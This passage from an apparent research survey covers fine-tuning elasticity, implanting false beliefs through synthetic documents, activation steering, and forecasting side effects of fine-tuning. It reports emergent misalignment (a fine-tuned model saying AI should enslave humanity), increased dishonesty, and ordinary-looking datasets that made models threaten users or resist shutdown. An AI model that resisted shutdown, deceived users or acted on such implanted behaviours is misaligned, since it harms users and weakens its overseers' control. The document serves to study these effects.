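Ji and colleagues looked for two signs of elasticity. One is resistance, which means that a model is easier to move towards its original behaviour than away from it. To test this, they fine-tuned three Llama models, saved each one at three points, and collected the outputs of every saved version. They then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower loss, meaning better predictions, in all 27 comparisons. The gap ranged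 from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to large (0.2268 against 0.3229).

Rebound means a model returns to its earlier behaviour faster the further fine-tuning has moved it. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores dropped faster and ended lower after the negative training. The drop was steep at first, then levelled off.

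Larger models rebounded more. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones had a steeper initial drop and a slower later decline. More pretraining had the same effect in versions of the small TinyLlama model saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. If the trend continued, fine-tuning would become less durable as models grew, but three model sizes and a narrow range of pretraining amounts aren't enough to show that it will.

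### Objections to elasticity

The theorem describes a model that learns from all the datasets together. In practice, developers fine-tune after pretraining, usually without most of the old data, so the latest examples can have influence far out of proportion to their number. The result also relies on an assumption about how probabilities are distributed within each dataset, which Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation. In a simpler case, where the datasets share no texts and the model mixes them in proportion to their size, adding new data would increase the number of bits needed to encode each old text by the same amount, whichever dataset it came from.

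The results have other possible explanations too. The resistance test compares losses on two different sets of outputs, and the earlier versions' outputs may be easier to predict. In the rebound test, the negative examples train the model towards the opposite behaviour. A model that has already learned to write film reviews from 10,000 positive ones may need fewer examples to learn negative ones. Larger models may also drop faster because they learn more from each example. A pull towards pretraining alone would not explain why the models with the most positive training ended lowest.

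Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, test this better by following the safety training with general instruction data unrelated to safety. The models still became less safe, which is evidence that they can drift without training on opposite examples. The drift can also lead away from bad behaviour. When Huang and colleagues trained models on harmful answers and then on harmless ones, the harmful behaviour also disappeared within a few steps.

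Their theory attributes the drift to the narrowness of what the model learned. In its simplest form, the pull on a model that gives good answers with probability S is

−S × (narrowness of good answers) + (1 − S) × (narrowness of bad answers)

Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. It is 1 if every answer continues the same way and 0.1 if ten continuations are equally likely. Suppose S is 0.9 and the bad answers have a narrowness of 0.1. The pull at the first word is −0.89 if all the good answers start with the same word of refusal, and −0.08, about eleven times weaker, if they start in ten equally common ways. In the experiments, models trained on more varied safe answers became safer and lost their safety more slowly. Nobody can measure these forces directly in a large model, so the experiments support the theory's general predictions but not its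 exact formula.

Huang and colleagues also found that a model that has drifted back to its original behaviour differs from one that never changed. They trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it until the scores were close to the original level, and then repeated the first training. Models learned faster the second time if the first round had been longer. This means some effect of the first round remained in the weights even after the reversal had restored the measured behaviour.

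Fine-tuning can achieve its target even if further training easily reverses the result. For example, a model may give safe answers until someone trains it on unsafe ones. Elasticity concerns how long a behaviour lasts under further training, which matters most when a developer publishes the weights or plans more training. It may not matter to a company that keeps the weights private and stops training.

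The durability of implanted beliefs is largely untested. Wang and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which a model could not tell its implanted beliefs from its real ones even after further training to distinguish them. Jose and Stastny cite work from 2026 in which the effects of training on documents about alignment often did not last through later training.

### Telling a failed method from an unattainable target

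Slocum and colleagues tested many variations, several of which would have looked like failures on their own. Someone who had tried only AlphaEdit might have concluded that Llama could not be made to believe false claims.

| Poor result | Change that improved it |
|---|---|
| 500 documents produced little belief | 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens |
| Rewordings of a single description worked for direct questions but much less well for indirect ones | Many different kinds of document, with the total number unchanged |
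| Training only a minimal set of added weights (LoRA of rank 1) worked poorly after one pass over the documents | Ten passes |
| Training on the assistant's side of invented chats worked less well than documents | Training on both sides of the chats |

The amount of data mattered most for blatant errors. On plausible claims, a few thousand documents repeated many times worked about as well as 40,000 different ones. On the claim about "ignore" comments, the same reduction lowered belief from 80% to 50%. Belief in blatant errors was still rising as the number of documents grew, so the results at 40,000 don't show the highest belief achievable. Documents for one claim cost about $80, so a larger test is affordable.

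Mistakes in the data can also look like limits. Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the documents greatly strengthened belief. They later found that the model writing the first drafts had never received the description of the invented world, so some drafts contradicted it. Once they fixed this, revision helped only modestly. A researcher who had skipped the revision step might have attributed the weaker belief to the target model rather than to the contradictions in the documents.

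More training may not help if the problem is the method. When Slocum and colleagues gave the editing method AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each fact, it did not consistently improve, although training on documents worked for the same claims. The editing methods in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) all struggled to change models' opinions, and did worse when the questions took a different form. Those results are evidence against the methods tested, but not against training on documents or combining several steps. Earlier training can matter too. Anthropic reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand.

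A stronger conclusion would need results that level off at about the same point as the data grow and become more varied, across several methods and model sizes. No one has reported this for blatant errors. Even then, the obstacle might be combining the false belief with other targets, since a developer usually wants the model to remain good at physics. A model that believed in cubic gravity would have to reject much of the physics it knows or hold contradictory beliefs. Training a new model from scratch on text that consistently describes cubic gravity would probably produce the belief, but would also change much else that the model knows.

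## Editing internal activations, and predicting when it works

Document training permanently changes a model's weights, but activation steering leaves them unchanged, so a developer can turn the steering up, down or off between answers. It often fails, though, and several groups have tried to predict when it will work.

### From two averages to a vector

Most steering vectors are the simple difference of averages described at the start. For N texts with a property, M texts without it and activations h at one layer, the formula is

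v = (1/N) Σ h(texts with the property) − (1/M) Σ h(texts without it)

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers per token. If formal stories averaged (3, 1) and informal ones (1, 2), the vector would be the difference, (2, −1). Adding it at a strength α of 0.5 would turn an activation of (1, 1) into (2, 0.5). The arithmetic is the same for real layers, which produce thousands of numbers. A strength of 1 shifts the activations by the full average difference, and a negative strength shifts them away from the property.

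Researchers usually find a good steering strength by trying many, but this does not help with the unsteerable behaviours that Tan and colleagues found in 2024. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites their paper, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, as reporting that steering vectors have the opposite of the intended effect on 30% to 50% of inputs.

### How often steering succeeds

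Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tested 150 concepts on the same 50 prompts with three small open models. Fifty were surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, fifty were conversational moves, such as asking a clarifying question, and fifty were broader, such as the persona of a caring peer. The researchers tried the difference of averages at 45 strengths and a second vector, taken from a classifier trained to tell the two groups of texts apart, at 18 strengths. This produced about 1.4 million texts.

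A language model labelled each text as under-steered, successful or over-steered, and its labels largely agreed with those of human annotators. For example, if the question is "What is machine learning?" and the target is emojis, an answer without emojis is under-steered, a sensible answer with an emoji is successful, and an answer that turns into a string of emojis is over-steered. Fan and colleagues excluded cases where the model already showed the concept without steering.

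| Model and vector | All concepts | Surface features | Conversational moves | Personas and topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, averages | 18.7% | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, classifier | 10.7% | 6.9% | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, averages | 22.2% | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, classifier | 23.2% | 14.7% | 29.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, averages | 16.1% | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
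| Llama 3.2 3B, classifier | 18.4% | 10.4% | 24.5% | 21.8% |

These success rates pool all the strengths, including ones that were far too weak or too strong, so they understate what careful tuning can achieve. As the strength rose, success became more common and then rarer, because over-steering replaced under-steering. For some concepts, the range of strengths that worked was so narrow that the texts went almost directly from under-steered to over-steered.

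The strength needed in one set-up doesn't predict the strength needed in another. On Qwen and Gemma, the classifier's vector needed strengths about 20 times larger than the difference-of-averages vector did. On Llama, the classifier's vector needed less than a twentieth of the strength it needed on the other two models.

### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues also built a predictor so that developers don't have to generate and judge every text in full. The steered model writes the first six tokens of its answer. The software then runs the same tokens through the model without steering and compares the two sets of activations at several layers. It measures how far the vector moved the activations and whether they moved in the vector's direction. A set of decision trees, trained on the labelled texts, uses these measurements to predict one of the three labels.

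The predictor's macro-F1 was about 0.80 for concepts in its training data, tested on new prompts, and about 0.72 for 30 new concepts. (These figures are for the difference of averages. Results for the classifier's vector were lower.) F1 combines precision, the share of a label's predictions that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the predictor finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

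Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If 60% of texts were under-steered, a predictor that always chose that label would be right 60% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be 0.25.

The predictor recognised over-steering most easily, with a recall of 87% to 93%. It had the most difficulty with successes, mislabelling 20% to 37% of them as under-steered. The first two tokens supplied over three quarters of the useful information. The direction the activations moved mattered more than the distance.

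This prediction comes after the developer has built a vector, chosen a strength and started generating text with it. She can use it to stop a bad answer early, but not to decide whether a concept is worth building a vector for.

The predictor is most useful for choosing a steering strength. In one test, it ranked all the strengths for each prompt, and the model then wrote full answers at up to 20 of them, stopping at the first success. This found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every strength, while generating about 11% of the tokens. But the search counts as successful if any attempt works, so it needs a judge that can recognise a good answer.

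### Which behaviours resist

Before building a steering vector, a developer could use the type of behaviour to predict whether steering will work. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared the results with those from a simple role prompt. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

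The vectors averaged 90.8 for personality traits such as extraversion and 71.3 for misbehaviour such as deception, both slightly above the prompt's scores. They averaged 67.1 for stock characters such as pirates and 51.4 for public figures such as Marie Curie, while the prompt scored about 89 for both. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate Marie Curie convincingly.

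Part of this ranking is doubtful. When Bas and Novak compare different steering strengths, stock characters and style features reach the highest scores, and personality traits peak lower. Public figures come last in both comparisons, so that finding is more reliable. Bas and Novak also applied every vector at the same layer and acknowledge that other layers might suit some behaviours better.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* varies how specific each goal is. A broad goal might be to sound enthusiastic, a narrower one to show enthusiasm through celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest to include the word "hooray". The table shows scores for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over goals about language, personality and sentiment. The scores run from 0 to 4 and combine the presence of the concept with fluency and relevance to the question.

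| Method | Broad goal | Manner specified | Wording specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |

The difference of averages worked as well as the prompt on broad goals, but barely better than no steering on exact wording. RePS, which trains the vector on pairs of good and bad answers, kept more of its effect on Gemma but fell to about 1.0 on the Qwen and Llama models tested.

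Many texts sound enthusiastic, so steering the model generally toward enthusiasm is enough. Only a text containing "hooray" meets the narrowest goal, and the model almost never writes that word unasked. Increasing the steering strength damaged the text and often still failed to produce the required wording. The paper also suggests that broad goals give cleaner and more consistent vectors.

Another likely reason is that a vector makes the same change to the activations at every token, whereas a particular word belongs in only one or two places. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others.

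Fan and colleagues' low success rates for emojis and capital letters fit this pattern. A simple program can check for an emoji or a particular word, but neither is necessarily easy to steer. All three studies tested whether a property was present, not whether the model could produce a chosen amount of it, so their results don't show whether a vector could give the teacher a story of medium formality or only a very formal one.

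### Measurements that predict success before steering

A developer can also look for signs of steerability inside the model. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, takes the activations at an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into token probabilities. Billa measures how often the correct next token is already the most probable, and uses the highest value at any layer to predict steerability. The method requires no training or steering.

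Across 24 concepts and five models, this forecast had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. For a concept about continents, the forecast was 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target token by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts about odd and even numbers, the forecast was below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. Measurements on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights also predicted the results for Llama, with a correlation of 0.85.

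This result is much stronger than those of other forecasts in this area, but the task was also much easier. Every target was a single token, so the forecast may not extend to whole texts. When Billa first compared five concepts with different formats and numbers of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18, which could be chance. The strong result came from a new set of concepts that all had two possible answers and consistent wording, and the behaviours developers care about are rarely that uniform.

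The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looks at the examples used to build the vector, covering 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were well separated along the vector. The thesis concludes that a vector is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

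Bas and Novak, by contrast, found no relation between separation and success across their 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). The two studies may have measured different things. The thesis takes into account the spread within each group, because widely spread groups can overlap even when their averages are far apart. Bas and Novak used a plain difference, which their paper describes in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores. They also judged free text instead of two-choice answers.

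### What stronger steering costs

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured how much steering is possible within a fixed limit on lost accuracy. It covered seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, in four models, each with seven or eight billion weights. Steering each behaviour up and down in every model gave 56 combinations.

For each one, Raj looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on any of three general tests by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To allow for chance, even the largest drop in the confidence interval had to be within the limit. Raj then repeated the tests on new questions without changing the strength.

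| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Still effective and within budget on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5% of 24) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7% of 55) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8% of 56) |

Steering reliably changed behaviour, moving the average probability of the chosen answer on new questions by about 12 percentage points in the intended direction, the same as on the questions used to select the strength. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Most failures came from lost accuracy, although Raj notes that some of those at the 1-point budget may be due to the cautious statistics rather than a real loss.

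The budget limited losses only on the abilities that Raj had chosen to test. With the strengths selected for a 3-point budget, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 10.24 points on average, though each model was tested on only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, increased by 6.63%.

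Steering that controlled two-choice answers did not always control free text. Steering towards flattery raised the flattery score from 2.29 to 2.77 on a four-point scale, and steering away lowered it to 1.35. But for hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) attributes some of the lost ability to changes in attention. In the form of steering it examines, the vector changes which earlier tokens the model draws information from. Side effects also depend on the language of the prompt. When Yang and colleagues steered the smaller Gemma model with the difference of averages, the score for the target concept rose by about 0.31 points on a two-point scale in English and four other languages. Fluency fell by 0.26 points in English and 0.58 in the others.

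### Forecasting side effects before any steering

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) first measured the side effects they wanted to predict. They steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and scored the resulting texts on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a side effect, which is roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour.

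Comparing two steering vectors is a common way to guess whether they have similar effects, but it can't work in general. The similarity of A to B equals that of B to A, while steering towards A can affect B differently from how steering towards B affects A. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with clear effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation, and which measure was best depended on the model.

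Ong and colleagues instead estimate what a vector will have become by the time it reaches a later layer. From one to two thousand ordinary texts, they learn a matrix W that predicts later activations from earlier ones. They also train a probe r for each behaviour, which estimates from the later activations how strongly a text shows it. The forecast for steering behaviour i and measuring behaviour j is

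forecast = (W v_i) · r_j

Steering should increase behaviour j if the result is positive and reduce it if the result is negative. The developer can make this forecast without using any steered text, but needs a vector that is known to work.

Among the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. The rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, while two halves of the measurements had a correlation of 0.79 or more. These results exclude the 21 to 30 of 67 behaviours in each model that the probes could not reliably detect. A developer can use the method to choose what to test, but can't rely on it to rule out a particular side effect.

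Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied vectors from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations down into a few active features out of many thousands, each with its own direction. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and recorded whether each feature had a consistent effect across contexts and how many other features it disturbed. A regression predicted these outcomes from properties such as how closely a feature's direction resembles those of other features. For features left out of the regression, its predictions had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.63 with the main measures of consistency and disturbance.

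Duan used the predictions to select features that should steer cleanly, and compared them with features predicted to steer badly. The results differed by model. In GPT-2, the selected features were both more consistent and less disruptive. In Pythia they were only more consistent, and in Llama only less disruptive. In Gemma they were slightly less disruptive, but a small difference in the strength of the effects between the two groups may explain that.

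The property that best predicted disturbance also changed, from similarity to other directions in GPT-2 to the size of the feature's direct effect on the next token in Llama. A rule learned on one model therefore can't simply be applied to another. Duan's regression is also fitted to measured results, so a developer with a new model would have to steer some of its features before she could forecast the rest. The method of Ong and colleagues doesn't require this steering, but she would still have to refit W and the probes.

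### When a vector fails

The failure of one steering vector is weak evidence that a behaviour is out of reach, even for activation steering. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) changed only where the activations came from, and the results changed substantially. The choice of layer also matters. Billa tried to change the answer "London" to "Paris" in two small models. Steering at the middle layer, the usual choice, had no effect, but steering at the layer predicted to work best changed the answer in both models.

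Prompting can succeed where every vector tested has failed. *Steer Like the LLM* describes a prompt as steering that adapts to each token, which a constant vector can't do. Llama scored 89.1 for public figures when Bas and Novak told it whom to play, so the model had the knowledge that the vectors failed to bring out.

Training can also do more than a steering vector because it can adjust weights throughout the model and correct them based on the resulting text. When Yang and colleagues tested both methods on the smaller Gemma model, LoRA training added more than three times as much of the target concept as the difference-of-averages vector did.

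A steering vector may work even when a prompt fails. For hallucination, Bas and Novak's vector scored over 60 points higher than a prompt asking for the same behaviour.

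## Forecasting the side effects of fine-tuning from its data

Fine-tuning can produce the behaviour a developer wanted and still fail, because it can also change how the model behaves in situations that the training data never mentioned. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case reported by Anthropic in which a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The problem was discovered only after release. Testing can reveal such side effects, but only after the model has been trained, and only in behaviours the developer thinks to test. Several groups have therefore tried to predict side effects from the data.

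### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example comes from Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a summary of their article in *Nature*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

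Other researchers have since produced the same effect with bad medical advice, with examples of cheating on harmless tasks, and even with data in which each example is unobjectionable on its own, such as unpopular tastes in music. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that most studies use roughly fifty questions or fewer and reduce the answers to a single rate. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with the same overall rate often had quite different faults, so a useful forecast has to specify which bad behaviour to expect.

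Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that models learn to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad behaviour strengthens a villainous one. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero when a set of activation directions linked to such a character was removed throughout fine-tuning.

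In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that this misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They ran the original models on the training prompts, averaged the activations at one layer, and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When a prompt told the model to play a villain, distance made no difference, which suggests that fine-tuning works differently from such a prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 neighbouring prompts and report the best layer for each model, so forecasts for single prompts would be less accurate. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also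 predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning.

Superficial features of the data also matter, and a forecast based only on what the examples mean would miss their influence. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but the apparent cure was largely due to differences in answer length.

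### Turning the problem into forecasting questions

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a set of over 5,000 questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks for the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure more common.

Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one fault in one field, such as business advice that praises a customer's bad ideas. Chen and colleagues kept only examples that an AI safety reviewer would not flag. Six datasets contain correct answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two real collections of training data, and most have faulty examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

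To determine which failures emerged, Chen and colleagues gave the models 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode before and after fine-tuning. Each question had four options, one of which was bad. A failure counted as having emerged if the model chose the bad options significantly more often than before and the increase exceeded the drift that harmless fine-tuning caused in the same model.

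Forecasters could learn from results for the 12 weaker models. The test had 426 questions, covering the five strongest models and nine held-out datasets. The failure emerged in 95 of the questions, a base rate of about 22%.

With that base rate, always answering "no" is right 78% of the time, so accuracy is not very informative. Chen and colleagues mainly use AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher number to a random case where the failure emerged than to a random case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, whatever the base rate. The test has 95 cases where the failure emerged and 331 where it did not, which form 31,445 pairs. A forecaster with an AUROC of 0.8 ranks about 25,000 of them correctly.

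| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, asked about itself | 0.448 |
| Frontier models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on the forecasting questions | 0.682 |
| How often the failure mode emerged in earlier runs, and nothing else | 0.713 |
| Frontier models shown how weaker models reacted to the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Four signals combined by a regression | 0.801 |

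The frontier models were given 100 training examples, a definition of the failure and the target model's starting rate of that failure, but none of them beat a forecast based only on the failure mode's past frequency.

The target models did worse than chance at forecasting their own behaviour, but this is weak evidence about self-knowledge because they were also less capable than the frontier models. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested self-knowledge more directly by asking models about their current behaviour. When the models saw a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28.

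### Four signals available before training

The most accurate forecaster combines four numbers:

- F, the failure mode's base rate, is how often that failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- C, coherence, is how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards this particular failure. GPT-5 searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 examples and writes a short report, from which another model gives a score.
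- B, breadth, is the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the failure modes. It reflects the finding that data with one fault often cause several others.
- S, the starting rate, is how often the target model chooses the bad options before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression, fitted to the earlier runs, turns them into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = −1.97 + 0.96F − 0.50C + 2.40B − 0.19S

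Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. The forecast rises to 48% if the dataset scores one standard deviation higher on both coherence and breadth. It rises to 71% if the failure mode is also one standard deviation more common. Coherence and breadth nearly always rise together, and leaving coherence out made the forecasts no worse, so the negative weight on coherence does not mean that coherent bad data are safer.

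The base rate contributes most to the overall score. Removing it lowered AUROC from 0.797 to 0.655, while removing the two signals that come from reading the data lowered it to 0.736. (These comparisons use a slightly smaller training set than the headline figure.) But the base rate is the same for every dataset, so it can't help a developer decide which of two datasets is safer. Reading the data matters most for that decision. When Chen and colleagues compared only cases with the same failure mode, the base rate alone scored exactly 0.5. Adding the starting rate, which distinguishes between models, raised this to 0.70, and reading the data raised it to 0.79.

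The forecaster uses little information about the model, because three of its signals are the same for every model and the starting rate has only a small weight. Chen and colleagues therefore describe it mostly as an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. In their analysis of the earlier runs, up to 40% of the variation came from particular datasets affecting particular models differently, although some of that is noise.

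### How far to trust a warning

On a version of the test with equal numbers of both outcomes, the forecaster's yes-or-no answers were right 69.7% of the time. Real cases are less evenly divided. If the failure occurs in 22% of cases and the forecaster is equally accurate for both outcomes, about 40% of its warnings will be correct, and the failure will still occur in about 11% of the cases it labels safe. This accuracy is good enough for deciding which datasets to examine first, but not for approving one without testing the trained model.

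The AUROC of 0.801 is also less certain than 426 questions would suggest, because six of the nine test datasets are versions of the same collection, UltraChat. When Chen and colleagues divided the models and datasets at random 200 times, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. All the results come from supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, so they don't show whether the method would work for reward training or much larger datasets.

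The multiple-choice questions are another weakness because, as with activation steering, the results may not carry over to conversation. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem when they used the forecasts to clean training data. Their software removed 244 of 1,000 UltraChat conversations for showing a predicted fault. Models trained on the rest chose fewer bad options than models trained on all 1,000, but for GPT-4.1, removing 244 conversations at random worked better than removing the flagged ones.

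They then had another model hold 1,500 conversations, each up to 30 turns long, with each version of GPT-4.1 and rate from 1 to 10 how concerning that version's behaviour was. The average rating was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between the last two could easily be chance. UltraChat has few faults to remove, so this is a weak test of filtering. When a tenth of the data was flattering business advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another, but they measured this only with the multiple-choice test.

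### Predicting task scores, with and without a trial run

Developers also want to know whether fine-tuning will achieve its main purpose. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predicted what a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion weights would score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They had results from over 1,300 fine-tuning runs with different datasets and settings. The scores varied so widely that always guessing the average would have given a typical error of about 17 points.

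Some of the predictors require no training and describe only the dataset, such as its size, its share of near-duplicates and how well the original model already predicts its text. Others come from a trial run of 100 training steps, which took about eight minutes and showed how steadily the model's errors fell. The approach resembles predicting the outcome of activation steering from the first few tokens.

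| Information used | Typical error | Predictions within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset only | 3.50 points | 49.3% |
| Trial run only | 3.38 points | 55.6% |
| Both | 1.47 points | 95.1% |

Only the forecast in the top row was made before any training, as Chen and colleagues' forecasts were. Using forecasts that included the trial run, a developer who wanted scores above 55% could have skipped nearly two thirds of the full runs and still kept 94.5% of the successful ones. In one run with a poor forecast, the predictor flagged unstable training and duplicated data. Correcting both raised the score from 20.2% to 48.7%.

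These forecasts are much more accurate than the ones about misalignment, but the task was easier. The predictor learned from hundreds of runs with the same model and the same test, whereas Chen and colleagues tested theirs on new models and new data. For Llama 3 8B, Luo and colleagues had to fit a separate predictor, and with only 400 runs its typical error was 5 points. They also warn that *TuneAhead* is not a safety filter. A model could reach the predicted score while becoming less honest.

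How long should a trial run be? Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, divide the expected squared error of the best possible forecast after c training steps into two parts:

error(c) = floor + V(c)

The floor is the uncertainty that would remain after observing the entire run, and V(c) is the additional uncertainty from having seen only c steps. They prove that, once training has settled into a stable phase, V(c) can fall no faster than K/c^a, where K and a depend on the task and the training method. At that rate, halving V(c) requires observing twice as many steps if a is 1, and 16 times as many if a is 0.25.

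In the experiments, uncertainty fell quickly for classifying the sentiment of short texts, so the dataset alone was nearly enough for a forecast. It fell slowly for school mathematics problems, where a short trial run gave unstable predictions. For tasks with ambiguous or wrongly labelled examples, the minimum uncertainty was high, and longer trials hardly helped. That minimum depends on what the observer records, though. Someone who kept the final weights could test them, which would leave only the randomness of the test.

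A trial run might also reveal side effects, but neither paper tests this. The developer would still have to know which behaviours to measure.

### Harmless-looking data with surprising effects

Ye and colleagues deliberately produced data whose side effects should be hard for any forecaster to predict. Their software searched for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that would give a small Qwen model one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as threatening the user or talking as if it lived in the 19th century. One of the 6,575 datasets they kept consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

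They then asked 21 machine-learning researchers to guess which of the eight behaviours a dataset would cause. Many datasets caused several, so random guesses would have been right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. Both scores overstate forecasting skill, because 67% of the datasets made the model resist being shut down, and giving that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

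GPT-5.6 Sol had done no better than chance on the balanced test in *Alignment Forecasting*, where it had to judge whether a particular failure would emerge at all. The test here guaranteed that the dataset had an effect and only required the model to pick it from a list. A developer with a new dataset would not know whether it has a side effect and would have no list of candidates.

Most of the effects seem to come from the data rather than from one model's quirks, since 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested. That share was only 53% among the datasets whose effect three AI forecasters had all failed to guess. Some effects also failed to reappear when Ye and colleagues trained the same model on the same data again, so even an ideal forecaster could give only a probability for those datasets.

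### Effects that depend on earlier training

Reading a dataset is not enough to forecast a side effect if its cause lies in what the model learned earlier. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about invented characters, much as other researchers implant false beliefs. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After this training, the models showed neither behaviour.

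Hahm and colleagues then fine-tuned the models only on harmless examples of the duck style. The models began urging users to let their friendships lapse, but models that had never seen the documents did not. Across three characters and two models, the behaviour missing from the fine-tuning data rose from 0% of answers to between 23% and 93%. Fine-tuning on a similar behaviour, such as explaining science like a teacher, raised it to at most 10%.

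Chen and colleagues' four signals could not predict this. A model that has read about Ducky and one that has not would both start at 0%, and the fine-tuning data would be the same. However well the forecaster analysed that data, it would have to give both models the same probability, which would be too low for one or too high for the other.

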